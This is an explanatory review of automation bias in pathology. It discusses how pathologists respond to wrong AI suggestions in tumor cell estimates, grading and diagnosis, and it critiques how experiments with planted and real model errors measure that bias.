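# Automation bias in pathologists given wrong AI suggestions

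## What automation bias means in pathology

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself, which leads users to repeat the system's errors. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later among doctors using software that advises on diagnosis and treatment. Research on pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, began late. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) present their experiment in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* as the first to measure the bias in computational pathology, the use of image-analysis software on tissue slides.

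### Slides, patches and suggestions

Technicians mount a slice of tissue a few thousandths of a millimeter thick on glass and stain it, usually with hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), two dyes that turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other material pink. The pathologist views the slide through a microscope, or a scan of it on a screen, and judges from the shape and arrangement of the cells whether the tissue contains a tumor and, if so, what type it is and how aggressive it looks.

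An image patch is a region cut from a digitized slide and shown on its own. In *Pathologist Computer-Aided Diagnostic Scoring of Tumor Cell Fraction*, Frei, Oberson and colleagues (2023) used patches a quarter of a millimeter on each side. Patches make answers easy to compare because every reader judges the same cells. But readers can't see the rest of the slide, and they often don't have the patient's history. Rosbach and colleagues concede that the missing clinical background may have made their participants less diligent than they are at work.

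Three tasks matter for what follows. Estimating tumor cell percentage means judging what share of the cells in an area are tumor cells. Grading means placing a tumor in one of a few ordered classes according to how much its cells and their arrangement differ from normal tissue; a higher grade generally means a more aggressive tumor. Finding mitoses means picking out dividing cells, which are small, scattered and easy to confuse with dying cells. For several cancers, the number of mitoses helps determine the grade.

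The software gives a number for the percentage, a grade or a class such as "benign" for the diagnosis, and marks on individual cells for the mitoses. One screen can combine several of these. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), pathologists saw the patch with the algorithm's percentage beside it and could switch on colored dots over the cells, rust red for tumor and teal for everything else. The screen also showed, as examples, the tumor cell and the non-tumor cell that the model had classified with the highest confidence. Dots of this kind give the reader something to check that a bare number or grade does not, because a red dot on an inflammatory cell is a visible mistake.

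### Why laboratories need a minimum share of tumor cells

Some cancer drugs work only against tumors with a particular mutation, so laboratories test the tumor's DNA before treatment. The sample always contains normal cells too, and their DNA is tested along with the tumor's. Every cell carries two copies of most genes, and a typical mutation changes only one of them. The percentage of gene copies that are mutated is therefore about half the percentage of tumor cells. In a sample with 25% tumor cells, for example, roughly one copy in eight is mutated. *Molecular Diagnostics for Precision Medicine in Colorectal Cancer* uses this rule to check whether a test result is plausible.

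The test misses the mutation when there are too few mutated copies. In the dilution experiment in *Limited copy number*, researchers mixed DNA from a mutated cancer cell line with normal DNA and sequenced the mixtures directly, which reads all the copies in the tube together. They could easily see the mutation when 20% of the copies carried it, but could barely see it at 10%.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, take 25% tumor cells as the minimum for direct DNA sequencing, which puts the mutated copies at 12.5%, inside the range where the signal fades. Panels that examine many genes at once generally require at least 20% tumor nuclei, according to *Calculating the Tumor Nuclei Content for Comprehensive Cancer Panel Testing* (2020). Although the 25% threshold is specific to one method, it matters for research on automation bias because Rosbach and colleagues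 use it to score estimates. They count an estimate as correct if it falls on the same side of 25% as the ground truth, the reference answer against which they score both reader and algorithm. Under this coarse rule, if a patch has a true value of 30%, an estimate of 90% counts as correct and an estimate of 24% counts as wrong.

Overestimating the proportion of tumor cells can cause different harm from underestimating it. Suppose a sample has 15% tumor cells, which is below the laboratory's limit for the test, but the pathologist writes 30%, which is above it. The sample contains so much normal DNA that the test misses the tumor's mutation and comes back negative, and the patient may then miss a drug that targets the mutation. *Tissue management in precision medicine* advises laboratories to call a negative result inconclusive when the sample is below the limit, so a laboratory following this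 advice would have reported the result as inconclusive if the pathologist had written 15%. An underestimate may lead to an unnecessary second biopsy, according to *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis*. Rosbach and colleagues consider the consequences of underestimation generally less severe.

### How far off pathologists are without help

Pathologists estimate the percentage of tumor cells by eye because counting every cell by hand takes too long for routine work. In Smits, Kummer and colleagues (2014), *The estimation of tumor cell percentage for molecular testing by pathologists is not accurate*, nine pathologists estimated this percentage in marked areas on 47 slides of lung tumors. They answered in categories, most of them ten percentage points wide, and the researchers compared the answers with a manual count. On average, the lowest and highest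 estimates for a slide were 6.3 categories apart. A third of all estimates differed from the count by at least three categories. With 20% as the lower limit for testing, 72 estimates were of samples that had too few tumor cells, and in 27 of these (38%) the pathologist had judged the sample sufficient.

That study had few readers and is more than a decade old, but later work has found a similar spread. Frei and colleagues asked 69 pathologists at a Swiss national seminar to estimate the percentage in ten regions of colorectal cancer, which the team had chosen for their variety. For one region, estimates ranged from 20% to 90%. Across all ten, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates averaged 52 percentage points. The group's mean did not differ significantly from the true values because high and low estimates cancelled out. However, a patient usually gets only one pathologist's estimate.

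Part of the difficulty is the definition. The tumor cell percentage refers to the number of cells, not the area they cover. Tumor cells are often much larger than the inflammatory cells around them, so a few can fill half the picture and still be a small minority. Laboratories also disagree on the method. Rice reports in the magazine *CAP TODAY* that of 57 laboratories, 70% compared cell numbers and 28% compared areas. Her example is a lung cancer specimen that could easily meet a test's 20% tumor cell requirement if judged by area but fails when judged by number.

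All this makes the task a natural one to automate, but it also makes it hard for pathologists to dispute the software's estimate. A pathologist whose own estimate could well be twenty points off has little reason to reject one that differs from it by ten.

### Acting on a wrong suggestion and missing what the software missed

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) quotes a common definition of automation bias, the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review of the medical evidence, defines it more simply as a tendency to over-rely on automation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concluded from earlier experiments that it affects both novices and experts.

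Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion, such as when the software marks a dying cell as a mitosis and the pathologist counts it. An omission error is missing something because the software didn't flag it, such as when a pathologist who is going from mark to mark misses an unmarked mitosis.

Lyell and colleagues measured both omission and commission errors, though with medical students prescribing drugs rather than pathologists examining tissue. Each of 120 students worked through nine cases in a simulated prescribing system, and every case included one drug that was dangerous for the patient. Some cases had no alerts, some had a correct alert, and some had a false alert for a safe drug but none for the dangerous one. Students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of cases without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts, and 77.8% when the system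 failed to flag it. The increase from 49.1% to 77.8% is the omission effect. The commission effect was larger. Students withheld the safe drug in 7.4% of cases without alerts and 64.3% of cases with a false alert. The researchers had told them that the alerts were sometimes wrong and that they should always check the system's built-in drug reference.

Some of the students probably didn't look, but Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people made commission errors after viewing all the information they needed, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". An adopted error therefore doesn't show that the reader skipped checking.

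Research on tumor cell percentage deals mostly with commission errors, since the software produces a number for every patch and the reader either accepts or rejects it. Rosbach and colleagues therefore define their measure through commission errors. Omission fits search tasks better, such as finding mitoses. The two can overlap, because a percentage may be too low when the software has overlooked some tumor cells, and a reader who accepts that number has in effect overlooked them too.

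### Anchoring and false confirmation

Anchoring and false confirmation are easy to confuse with automation bias. Anchoring occurs when a number a pathologist has already seen pulls a later estimate toward it, whether or not that number is right. False confirmation occurs when an algorithm makes an error similar to the pathologist's own and so reinforces it. The invented cases below compare these effects, with 25% as the cutoff between a right and a wrong answer.

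| Case | True value | Reader alone | Suggestion | Reader's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias (commission) | 15% | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Anchoring | 60% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| False confirmation | 15% | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Useful correction | 15% | 30% | 15% | 15% |

In the automation bias case, the reader abandoned a correct answer for the algorithm's number and would now send an inadequate sample for testing. The anchored reader moved halfway toward a wrong number, making the estimate ten percentage points less accurate. But 50% and 60% are on the same side of the threshold, so a count of overturned answers would not include this case. Researchers instead measure anchoring by how far the estimate moves. The two effects can also overlap. A reader who moves from 20% to 30% because the algorithm suggested 40% has been anchored and has also crossed the threshold. Rosbach and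 colleagues follow earlier work in treating anchoring as an aspect of automation bias.

In false confirmation, the reader is already wrong and the software's wrong suggestion agrees, which removes a reason to reconsider. These errors can outnumber the correct answers that wrong advice overturns. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), replying to critics of an experiment in which 109 physicians told melanomas from harmless moles, sorted the diagnoses by whether the physician had been right before seeing the software's advice. When the advice was wrong, physicians ended with a wrong diagnosis 195 times. In 64 of those cases they had been right and changed their minds, and in the other 131 they had already been wrong and kept their diagnosis. It is unclear how many of the 131 errors the software is responsible for, since a physician with a wrong diagnosis would often have kept it without advice.

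### Why only wrong suggestions reveal the bias

Following a suggestion is not in itself an error, since software that is right more often than its user should change the user's mind fairly often. In the Swiss experiment by Frei and colleagues, the pathologists estimated the same ten regions again with the software's percentage and marked cells in view. They changed 477 of their 690 estimates, and 341 of those changes brought the estimate closer to the truth. In the melanoma data of Wies and colleagues, physicians switched from a wrong diagnosis to a correct suggestion 199 times, about three times as often as they gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. They also kept a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice 160 times, so distrust can leave errors uncorrected.

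A high rate of agreement with the AI is a poor measure of automation bias. When the suggestion is right, a pathologist who examined the tissue and agrees gives the same answer as one who copied the suggested number. Their answers differ only when the suggestion is wrong, so an experiment on automation bias needs to include wrong suggestions.

A shared wrong answer doesn't prove that a pathologist copied the software, because hard cases mislead people and software in the same way. In the randomized trial *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the researchers generated the software's diagnosis for one group of consultations but never displayed it. When that hidden diagnosis was wrong, the doctors still reached a matching wrong answer in 19 of 47 consultations (40.4%). Doctors who saw the wrong diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 (56.9%).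 Many of those 29 errors might have happened anyway, so the second group alone can't show how many the software caused. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish how much displaying the diagnosis added.

To tell whether a pathologist adopted the AI's answer or reached the same one independently, researchers need some record of what the pathologist would have answered alone. To get this record, Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts make estimates for the same 20 patches twice, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with the algorithm's percentage on the screen.

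## Choosing the wrong suggestions: planted errors and real model failures

Only wrong suggestions reveal automation bias. Researchers can plant them by deliberately changing a correct label or number, or they can run a working model and use its mistakes.

Researchers who plant errors can choose how many to insert, how large to make them and which images will carry them. If they pick the images at random, those images are on average no harder than the rest, so a drop in accuracy on them is probably caused by the wrong suggestions. But a planted error may look implausible. A randomly altered number may be one that no real program would give for that tissue, and a pathologist who notices one absurd suggestion may start to doubt the others.

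A real model's failures are the kind pathologists would see at work, but they tend to occur on hard images, where pathologists would make more mistakes even without AI suggestions. A low score on those images therefore reflects both the effect of the wrong suggestion and the difficulty of the image.

### Planted errors in cell labels

Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues (2020), in *Are fast labeling methods reliable?*, asked ten pathology experts to label individual cells, first alone and then, after a two-week break, by correcting labels that were already on the image. The team wanted to know whether ready-made labels are a safe shortcut for producing training data for image-analysis models. There were three tasks, with 20 images each, and all the samples came from animals:

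- In fluid from the lungs of horses with asthma, the experts sorted cells into five types that are easy to tell apart.
- In fluid from horses that had bled into their lungs during exercise, they graded scavenger cells on a five-step scale according to how much iron pigment the cells contained. The amount of pigment varies continuously, so the boundaries between grades are hard to see.
- In skin tumors from dogs, they marked mitoses.

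The researchers planted errors in the ground truth labels. In the asthma images, they changed the cell type on 15 labels and deleted a few others. In the lung bleeding images, they deleted some labels, raised others by one grade, and added the kind of artifacts that detection software produces, such as two labels on one cell or a label where there is no relevant cell. In the tumor images, they deleted 149 mitosis labels, a fifth of the total, and put 149 false ones on other cells. The experts were told that a computer had generated the labels, but did not know that some were deliberately wrong.

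Marzahl and colleagues also varied how plausible their planted errors were. A classifier scored how much each falsely marked cell resembled a mitosis, and the team used the scores to select crude, medium and convincing fakes in about equal numbers. They used the same method to sort the deleted mitoses by how easy they were to spot.

The table compares the share of planted errors the experts left in place with how often they had been wrong about the same cells when working alone.

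| Task | Planted error | Left uncorrected | Wrong when working alone | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse asthma | Cell type changed | 22% | 14% | 8 |
| Horse asthma | Label deleted | 22% | 16% | 6 |
| Horse asthma | Artifact | 33% | 25% | 8 |
| Lung bleeding | Grade raised by one | 43% | 41% | 2 |
| Lung bleeding | Label deleted | 90% | 72% | 18 |
| Lung bleeding | Artifact | 46% | 40% | 6 |
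| Mitoses | Mark deleted, hard to spot | 82% | 74% | 8 |
| Mitoses | Mark deleted, medium | 74% | 57% | 17 |
| Mitoses | Mark deleted, easy to spot | 59% | 34% | 25 |
| Mitoses | False mark, crude | 71% | 14% | 57 |
| Mitoses | False mark, medium | 77% | 17% | 60 |
| Mitoses | False mark, convincing | 84% | 26% | 58 |

The share of planted errors left uncorrected can overstate reliance on the software, because experts make some of the same errors without it. In the lung bleeding images, the experts failed to restore 90% of the deleted labels, but they had missed 72% of those cells when working without software. For the raised grades, the error rates with and without software were almost the same. The software could still have shifted errors toward the planted grade, since an expert working alone could choose any of several wrong grades.

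False mitosis marks had by far the largest effect. In this task at least, experts often accepted planted errors that weren't convincing. They called 14% of the crude fakes mitoses when working alone, but accepted 71% when the cell was already marked. With or without a mark, they mistook convincing fakes for mitoses more often than crude ones, and the mark itself raised the error rate by nearly the same amount in all three groups.

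These are commission errors, but some may have happened because experts didn't bother to delete a false mark rather than because they believed it. An expert who is unsure about a cell and works alone leaves it unmarked by doing nothing, whereas doing nothing when a mark is already there means accepting it. The experiment can't distinguish between the two causes, although the wrong label ends up in the data either way.

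Deleting marks led to omission errors, and here the effect was largest for the mitoses that were easiest to spot. The experts missed most of the difficult ones anyway, so deleting those marks could add few errors. Work in mammography suggests that readers look less closely when a mark is missing. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that the median share of cancers readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the software wrongly gave the all-clear. Eye tracking showed fewer fixations and shorter gazes on those cases.

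Overall, the experts still did better with the labels. Their agreement with the ground truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.43 to 0.70 for mitoses, from 0.73 to 0.84 for asthma and from 0.47 to 0.59 for lung bleeding. The average time per image fell from 338 to 111 seconds for mitoses and from 106 to 15 seconds for asthma but hardly changed for lung bleeding. These gains are weak evidence of how useful a real model would have been in 2020, because the correct labels were the ground truth. An expert who accepted every mitosis label without looking would have found 80% of the true mitoses, and 80% of the labels would have been correct.

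Another weakness is that every expert worked alone first, so practice or haste in the second round could explain some of the differences. These are unlikely to explain a jump from 14% to 71%. Rosbach and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of over-trust and automation bias among pathologists. The false mitosis marks support this much better than the lung bleeding grades do.

### Real failures of a liver cancer model

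In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020) used their model's real mistakes instead of planting errors. The model distinguished hepatocellular carcinoma from cholangiocarcinoma, the two most common cancers that start in the liver. The distinction affects treatment because a liver transplant is an option for many patients with hepatocellular carcinoma but often not for those with cholangiocarcinoma. *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, a 2026 review, still counts the experiment among the clearest demonstrations in liver pathology that AI can both help and harm.

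Eleven pathologists at Stanford, from trainees to specialists in digestive diseases, diagnosed 80 slides, 40 of each cancer. The study used a crossover design, in which each pathologist read every slide once with the assistant and once without it, in two sessions at least two weeks apart. They had the assistant for half the slides in each session, and were randomly assigned to begin with or without it.

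To get a suggestion, the pathologists looked at the slide, cropped one or more squares of tumor half a millimeter wide and uploaded them. The assistant returned a probability for each cancer and a heatmap of the regions that favored each diagnosis. Kiani and colleagues averaged the probabilities over a pathologist's squares and counted the prediction as wrong if the true cancer averaged below 50%. Because pathologists chose their own squares, the same slide could have a correct prediction for one and a wrong prediction for another. The cutoff also treated a 45% probability for the true cancer the same as a 2% probability.

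The model was correct in 84.2% of the readings, compared with 89.8% for the pathologists alone. With the model's help, the pathologists reached 91.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant across the whole group. Kiani and colleagues split the results by tumor grade, which they used as a stand-in for difficulty, and found that the pathologists' accuracy depended heavily on whether the model's prediction was right. Grade 3 tumors, which look least like normal tissue, are the hardest to classify.

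| Tumor grade | Alone, all slides | With a correct prediction | With a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 1 and 2 | 91.7% | 98.2% | 65.4% |
| Grade 3 | 76% | 94.7% | 31.0% |

On grade 3 tumors, pathologists given a wrong prediction were right 31% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. The 45-point gap between that figure and the 76% doesn't measure the effect of wrong predictions, because the 76% covers all the grade 3 slides, while the 31% covers only those on which the model failed.

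### Why the comparison needs the same slides

Suppose the model is right on seven slides out of ten, and these are the easier ones, which pathologists working alone get right 90% of the time. They get the other three right 43% of the time, so their unaided average over all ten is 76%. If they score 31% on the three harder slides when shown wrong predictions, they are 45 points below that average, but the predictions lowered their score by only 12 points. The other 33 points reflect the difficulty of those slides. Comparing with the overall average also inflates the apparent benefit of correct predictions, which tend to fall on easier slides.

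These numbers are invented, but the liver model did fail more often on tumors that are hard to diagnose. The accuracies and confidence intervals that Kiani and colleagues published imply about 35 wrong predictions in 110 readings of grade 3 tumors (32%), compared with 104 in 770 readings of grades 1 and 2 (14%). Splitting the results by grade removes some of this imbalance, but slides of the same grade also differ in difficulty.

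The fair comparison is between pathologists' accuracy with and without the model's prediction, using only the slides that the model got wrong. Kiani and colleagues made this comparison. They combined the 139 readings made with a wrong prediction with the same pathologists' unaided readings of the same slides, and fitted a statistical model to all 278. The main article gives an odds ratio of 0.253 (95% confidence interval 0.126 to 0.507), but not the accuracy percentages with and without the prediction.

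Odds are the number of right answers for every wrong one. A pathologist who is right on 80% of such slides has odds of four to one. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.253 lowers the odds to about one to one, or 50% correct. A pathologist who starts at 60% would fall to about 28%.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate for the group. With a wrong prediction, the pathologists were right in about 79 of 139 readings, or 57%. Dividing the odds of a correct reading by the odds ratio of 0.253 gives an unaided accuracy of about 84% on the same slides. This is probably a little too high, because an odds ratio of this type describes one pathologist on one slide and usually lies further from 1 than a ratio of group averages. Wrong predictions lowered the group's accuracy by perhaps 25 percentage points, a large effect but smaller than in the raw comparison for grade 3.

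Kiani and colleagues also suggest that the pathologists may have relied more on the model when the case was difficult, but the evidence for this is weak. Accuracy fell by 45 percentage points on grade 3 and by 26 on the lower grades, but the odds of a correct reading fell by similar proportions, to about a seventh of the unaided level on grade 3 and a sixth on the lower grades. Both comparisons use unaided accuracy on all slides of the grade as the baseline, and the grade 3 figure depends on only about 35 readings.

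The pathologists chose which squares of each slide the model analyzed, and this may have weakened the link between model failure and difficulty. Kiani and colleagues suspect that the pathologists chose carelessly when the diagnosis seemed obvious. If so, some of the model's failures fell on easy slides, where a pathologist could ignore the wrong suggestion. An assistant that analyzes the whole slide would not fail for this reason.

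Both experiments are old for this technology. The liver model was trained on image patches from just 20 slides. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained on 88 million patches from about 40,000 lung slides, building on a general pathology model trained on 3.1 million slides. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without the lung model, four weeks apart, in another crossover trial. The tasks included telling benign from malignant tissue during surgery and identifying the organ where a metastasis had started.

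The model was wrong on only 15 of the 658 cases. With eight pathologists, this makes 120 readings with a wrong prediction, or 2.3% of the total. The final diagnosis was correct in 26 of these readings (22%). Tables published by Guo and colleagues show that when the pathologists read the same 15 cases unaided, they were right in 34 of 120 readings (28%), so accuracy was less than seven points lower with the wrong predictions. Comparing the 22% with the pathologists' unaided accuracy across the whole trial (83.2%) would put the loss at about 60 points, but most of that gap arises because these 15 cases were harder than average even without the model.

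The loss was small mainly because the pathologists had so few correct diagnoses to give up, so it doesn't show that they resisted wrong predictions. They gave up 12 of their 34 correct diagnoses, about a third, for the model's wrong one, and in four other readings they corrected a wrong diagnosis despite the model. Guo and colleagues report that the final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of the 120 readings. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had already been wrong without the model, so false confirmation may have been a more frequent problem than persuasion.

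Guo and colleagues also ranked the cases by how many of the eight pathologists got them right without help. Of the model's 15 failures, 13 were in the hardest third and none in the easiest third. The ranking is based on the same pathologists the study tested, so it is not an independent measure of difficulty, but the pathologists and the model were almost certainly failing on the same cases.

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in biopsies from the larynx in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*. Eight pathologists read 115 slides with and without a model that classified the tissue as normal, precancerous or cancerous. The model got six of the 39 slides with invasive cancer wrong, including slides with tissue cut at a misleading angle, tissue crushed during handling, and a cancer growing beneath a normal surface. It gave all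 six a low confidence score.

The pathologists missed the cancer in 19 of the 48 readings of these six slides with the software. For two of the slides, the pathologists who missed it with the software had also missed it without. For the other four, at least some of those who missed it had found it without the software. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues describe the errors as induced by the AI, but the 19 include mistakes the pathologists would have made anyway.

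A crossover design with a same-slide comparison solves the baseline problem, but it can't make the slides representative. The liver, lung and larynx experiments measure what happens when software errs on the cases where it tends to fail, but can't show whether pathologists would abandon a correct diagnosis on an easy slide, because the better models rarely fail there. This is a reason to keep planting errors even when good models are available. Software can also fail on easy slides after a change of scanner or staining method, and planted errors can test beforehand whether pathologists would notice.

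### How often the suggestions should be wrong

Researchers who rely on a good model get few wrong suggestions to study. The lung trial included 5,264 readings with the software, but in only 34 of them the prediction was wrong and the pathologist had been right alone. Those 34 readings came from at most 15 cases, so two or three different cases could have changed the result noticeably. The labeling experiment had far more opportunities for error, because ten experts and 149 false mitosis marks made almost 1,500 chances to accept a false mark in that task alone.

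Rare errors also make it harder to tell misleading advice from ordinary inconsistency. Pathologists who read the same slide twice sometimes change their diagnosis for reasons unrelated to the software. In the lung trial, pathologists were right alone but wrong with the software 32 times. The software's prediction was correct in 20 of those cases, so most of these errors did not come from following a wrong prediction.

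Some definitions of AI-induced error don't require the AI to have been wrong. *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (2026), which describes another crossover test with four pathologists, counts a case as "AI-induced" if a pathologist classified it correctly alone and incorrectly with the software. If the model is usually right, most of the cases counted this way could be ordinary inconsistency.

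Raising the error rate solves the counting problem but may change how readers behave. Someone who catches several bad suggestions in the first few images has good reason to check the rest more carefully or ignore them. The experiment would then measure trust in a poor tool and probably underestimate how readily people follow a good one. But a high error rate won't make readers suspicious if they don't notice the errors. In the labeling experiment, one in five mitosis marks was false, and the experts still left most of the false marks in place.

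Researchers can build trust first and introduce the errors later. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Other experiments have used higher error rates. Judging by the counts in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the software wrongly flagged an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, in about ten of the 20 brain scans. Readers still rated an aneurysm as more likely when they saw a false alarm. An error rate of one in two makes a small experiment possible, but few hospitals would keep software that was wrong so often.

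The error rate matters again when using the results to predict harm in practice. The simplest method is to multiply the share of cases in which the software is wrong by the share of those cases in which its error leads a pathologist to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. In the lung trial these shares were 2.3% and 10%, which gives the 12 correct diagnoses that became wrong in 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. In the same trial, pathologists changed a wrong diagnosis to a correct one 477 times, nearly always with a correct prediction on the screen.

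This multiplication works within one experiment, but it isn't reliable when the two numbers come from different experiments, such as the effect of the false mitosis marks and the 2.3% error rate of the lung model. Pathologists may check suggestions less when errors are rare, which would raise the harm per error. The errors that remain in a good model also fall on cases that pathologists often get wrong anyway, so those errors would have fewer correct diagnoses to overturn. A more direct test would give two groups of pathologists the same wrong suggestions on the same slides and vary only how many correct suggestions surround them.

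## Testing wrong suggestions in tumor grading and diagnosis

A tumor grade is a judgment about how the tissue looks, and two experts can give the same slide different grades. Researchers can't check a grade by counting cells, as they can with an estimate of tumor cell percentage, so they have to decide what makes a grade wrong before testing whether a wrong grade misleads pathologists.

### Deciding which grade is wrong

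Prostate cancer shows the difficulty. Pathologists grade it by the shape and arrangement of its glands. They give the most common growth pattern in the biopsy a number, usually from 3 to 5, do the same for a second pattern, and add the two numbers to get the Gleason score. They then use the score to assign the tumor to one of five grade groups. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Uropathology*, 3 + 3 is group 1, 3 + 4 is group 2, 4 + 3 is group 3, a score of 8 is group 4, and a score of 9 or 10 is group 5. Groups 2 and 3 differ only in whether pattern 3 or pattern 4 is more common, so a tumor with about equal amounts of each could reasonably go in either group.

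Researchers usually measure agreement on such scales with kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For Gleason scores, *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* gives typical values of 0.4 to 0.5 between general pathologists and 0.6 to 0.7 between specialists.

The usual solution is to ask several experts. When they disagree, researchers typically go with the majority, according to *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2024). If three experts out of five put a tumor in group 2 and the other two put it in group 3, the ground truth is group 2, and a suggestion of group 3 is wrong even though two experts chose it. A pathologist who moves from group 2 to group 3 after seeing that suggestion would count as misled. Researchers who plant errors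 can avoid this problem by suggesting only grades that none of the experts chose, but such suggestions are more likely to look absurd.

Another solution is to use the pathologist's own unaided answer as the reference. *Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* did this with biopsies from 130 consecutive cases at two Dutch hospitals. One of three specialists graded each biopsy alone, the software graded it, and the specialist then graded it again with its help. This design shows how often software changes a specialist's mind in daily practice. It can't show whether the specialist was misled, because corrected mistakes and adopted errors both count as changes to the first answer.

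### An experiment in which every suggestion was right

In *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions*, Meyer, Khademi and colleagues (2022) asked 116 pathologists and pathology students to grade 12 prostate biopsies in an online survey. The participants graded four slides without advice, four with a grade they believed came from an algorithm, and four with such a grade plus information about the algorithm's accuracy rate and how it reached its decisions. This let the researchers compare each participant's grading across the three conditions. The statistical analysis also allowed for differences between slides, according to an earlier version of the article, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence, With and Without Information, on Pathologists’ Decisions*.

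The experiment didn't use a working algorithm. According to CAP Today's summary, *Use of artificial intelligence in clinical diagnosis* (2022), participants always saw the correct grade, as agreed on by experts. A participant could therefore have scored perfectly by copying every recommendation without looking at the tissue. Because none of the suggestions were wrong, the experiment can't show how often pathologists adopt wrong ones.

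Accuracy was 87% without advice and 92% with correct advice. If these figures are the shares of answers that matched the experts' grade, correct advice removed about five of every 13 errors, and participants still gave a wrong grade in 8% of answers with the right one on the screen. Meyer and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 13.30, which is hard to reconcile with these percentages, since they give an odds ratio of about 1.7. Their model estimates the effect for one participant on one slide, which tends to give a larger ratio, but rarely one this much larger. The percentages are the safer guide to how much the answers changed.

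Information about the algorithm made no significant difference, but accuracy was already close to its maximum, leaving little room for improvement. The experiment also couldn't test whether such information makes pathologists more careful with wrong suggestions, which would be its most useful effect.

Meyer and colleagues conclude that pathologists are "willing to rely on AI regardless of accuracy or explanations". The data don't support this, because the accuracy of the advice never varied. To test the claim, researchers would have to give some participants advice that is right, say, 95% of the time and others advice that is right 60% of the time, then check whether both groups follow it equally often.

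Telling participants the algorithm's accuracy rate did not measurably change their answers. Participants with a high opinion of AI in general relied on the advice more, but opinions of this particular tool made no difference, CAP Today reports. Both findings come from a doubtful sample, because the researchers recruited through an open Facebook group and did not verify that participants were pathologists.

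The participants also decided faster with advice, but because the advice was always right, this doesn't show whether they checked the tissue less.

### Missed cancers in biopsies from the larynx

The larynx model of Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues did make wrong suggestions. It sorted biopsies into four ordered classes: normal tissue, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia and invasive carcinoma. Dysplasia is abnormal growth that can turn into cancer, and a carcinoma is invasive once it has grown into the tissue beneath the surface layer. No special stain can determine the right class, so pathologists have to judge by appearance. To establish the ground truth, two specialists classified the slides independently, then met to discuss the ones they disagreed on.

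The team had trained the model on 1,949 slides from 456 patients at a single Paris hospital. For each new slide, the pathologists saw the predicted class and a confidence score labeled "high" or "low". They could also switch on or off a heatmap of the regions behind the prediction. The confidence score is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely classes. If the model gives high-grade dysplasia 48% and invasive carcinoma 44%, the score is 4%, which means the model could easily have predicted the other class.

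The eight pathologists came from different French hospitals. The article describes seven of them. Two were newly certified and five were experienced, including three specialists in head and neck tumors. The team randomly assigned each pathologist to start with or without the model, and renamed the slides between the two readings to make them harder to recognize.

The pathologists found invasive cancer in about 94% of the 264 readings in which the model recognized it, and in 60% of the 48 readings in which the model missed it. This gap exaggerates the harm from the model's wrong suggestions, as it did with the liver model of Kiani and colleagues.

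The effect seems much smaller when compared with unaided readings of the same slides. Of the 19 readings in which both the model and the pathologist missed a cancer, the article appears to count five, from four slides, in which the same pathologist had found the cancer without the model. In the other 14, the pathologist would have missed the cancer both times, so the model at most reinforced an existing error. Some of the five could also reflect ordinary inconsistency between two readings. Overall, the published sensitivities imply that the pathologists missed about 54 cancers without the model and 35 with it.

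The team also looked at the opposite mistake, in which the model labels a case as cancer when it isn't. They write that the model labeled three cases of high-grade dysplasia as carcinoma, two of them with high confidence, and that the pathologists corrected all three. This would be good evidence of independent judgment, but the model's precision in the article's table of results implies six false alarms rather than three. The table also implies that the pathologists made about 30 false diagnoses of carcinoma with the model's help, and it isn't clear how many of these agreed with a false alarm.

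On average, the pathologists disagreed with the model on 32% of slides, but they corrected a mistake by the model in only about 30% of these disagreements. In many of the others, the model was right and the pathologist was wrong, most often about whether tissue was normal or had low-grade dysplasia.

Some of these supposed errors may be differences in habit. Zhu and colleagues warn that a model trained and tested on one pathologist's labels can reproduce that person's grading habits. The training and test slides in the larynx study came from the same hospital, so the model and the ground truth may both reflect local habits that pathologists from elsewhere don't have. A pathologist who rejected the model's suggestion on a borderline slide could then be marked wrong for following a different convention.

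The average kappa between pairs of pathologists rose from 0.62 without the model to 0.74 with it. Measuring agreement requires no ground truth, but it can't show whether the model helped or misled the pathologists, because kappa would also have risen if all eight had copied the same wrong answers.

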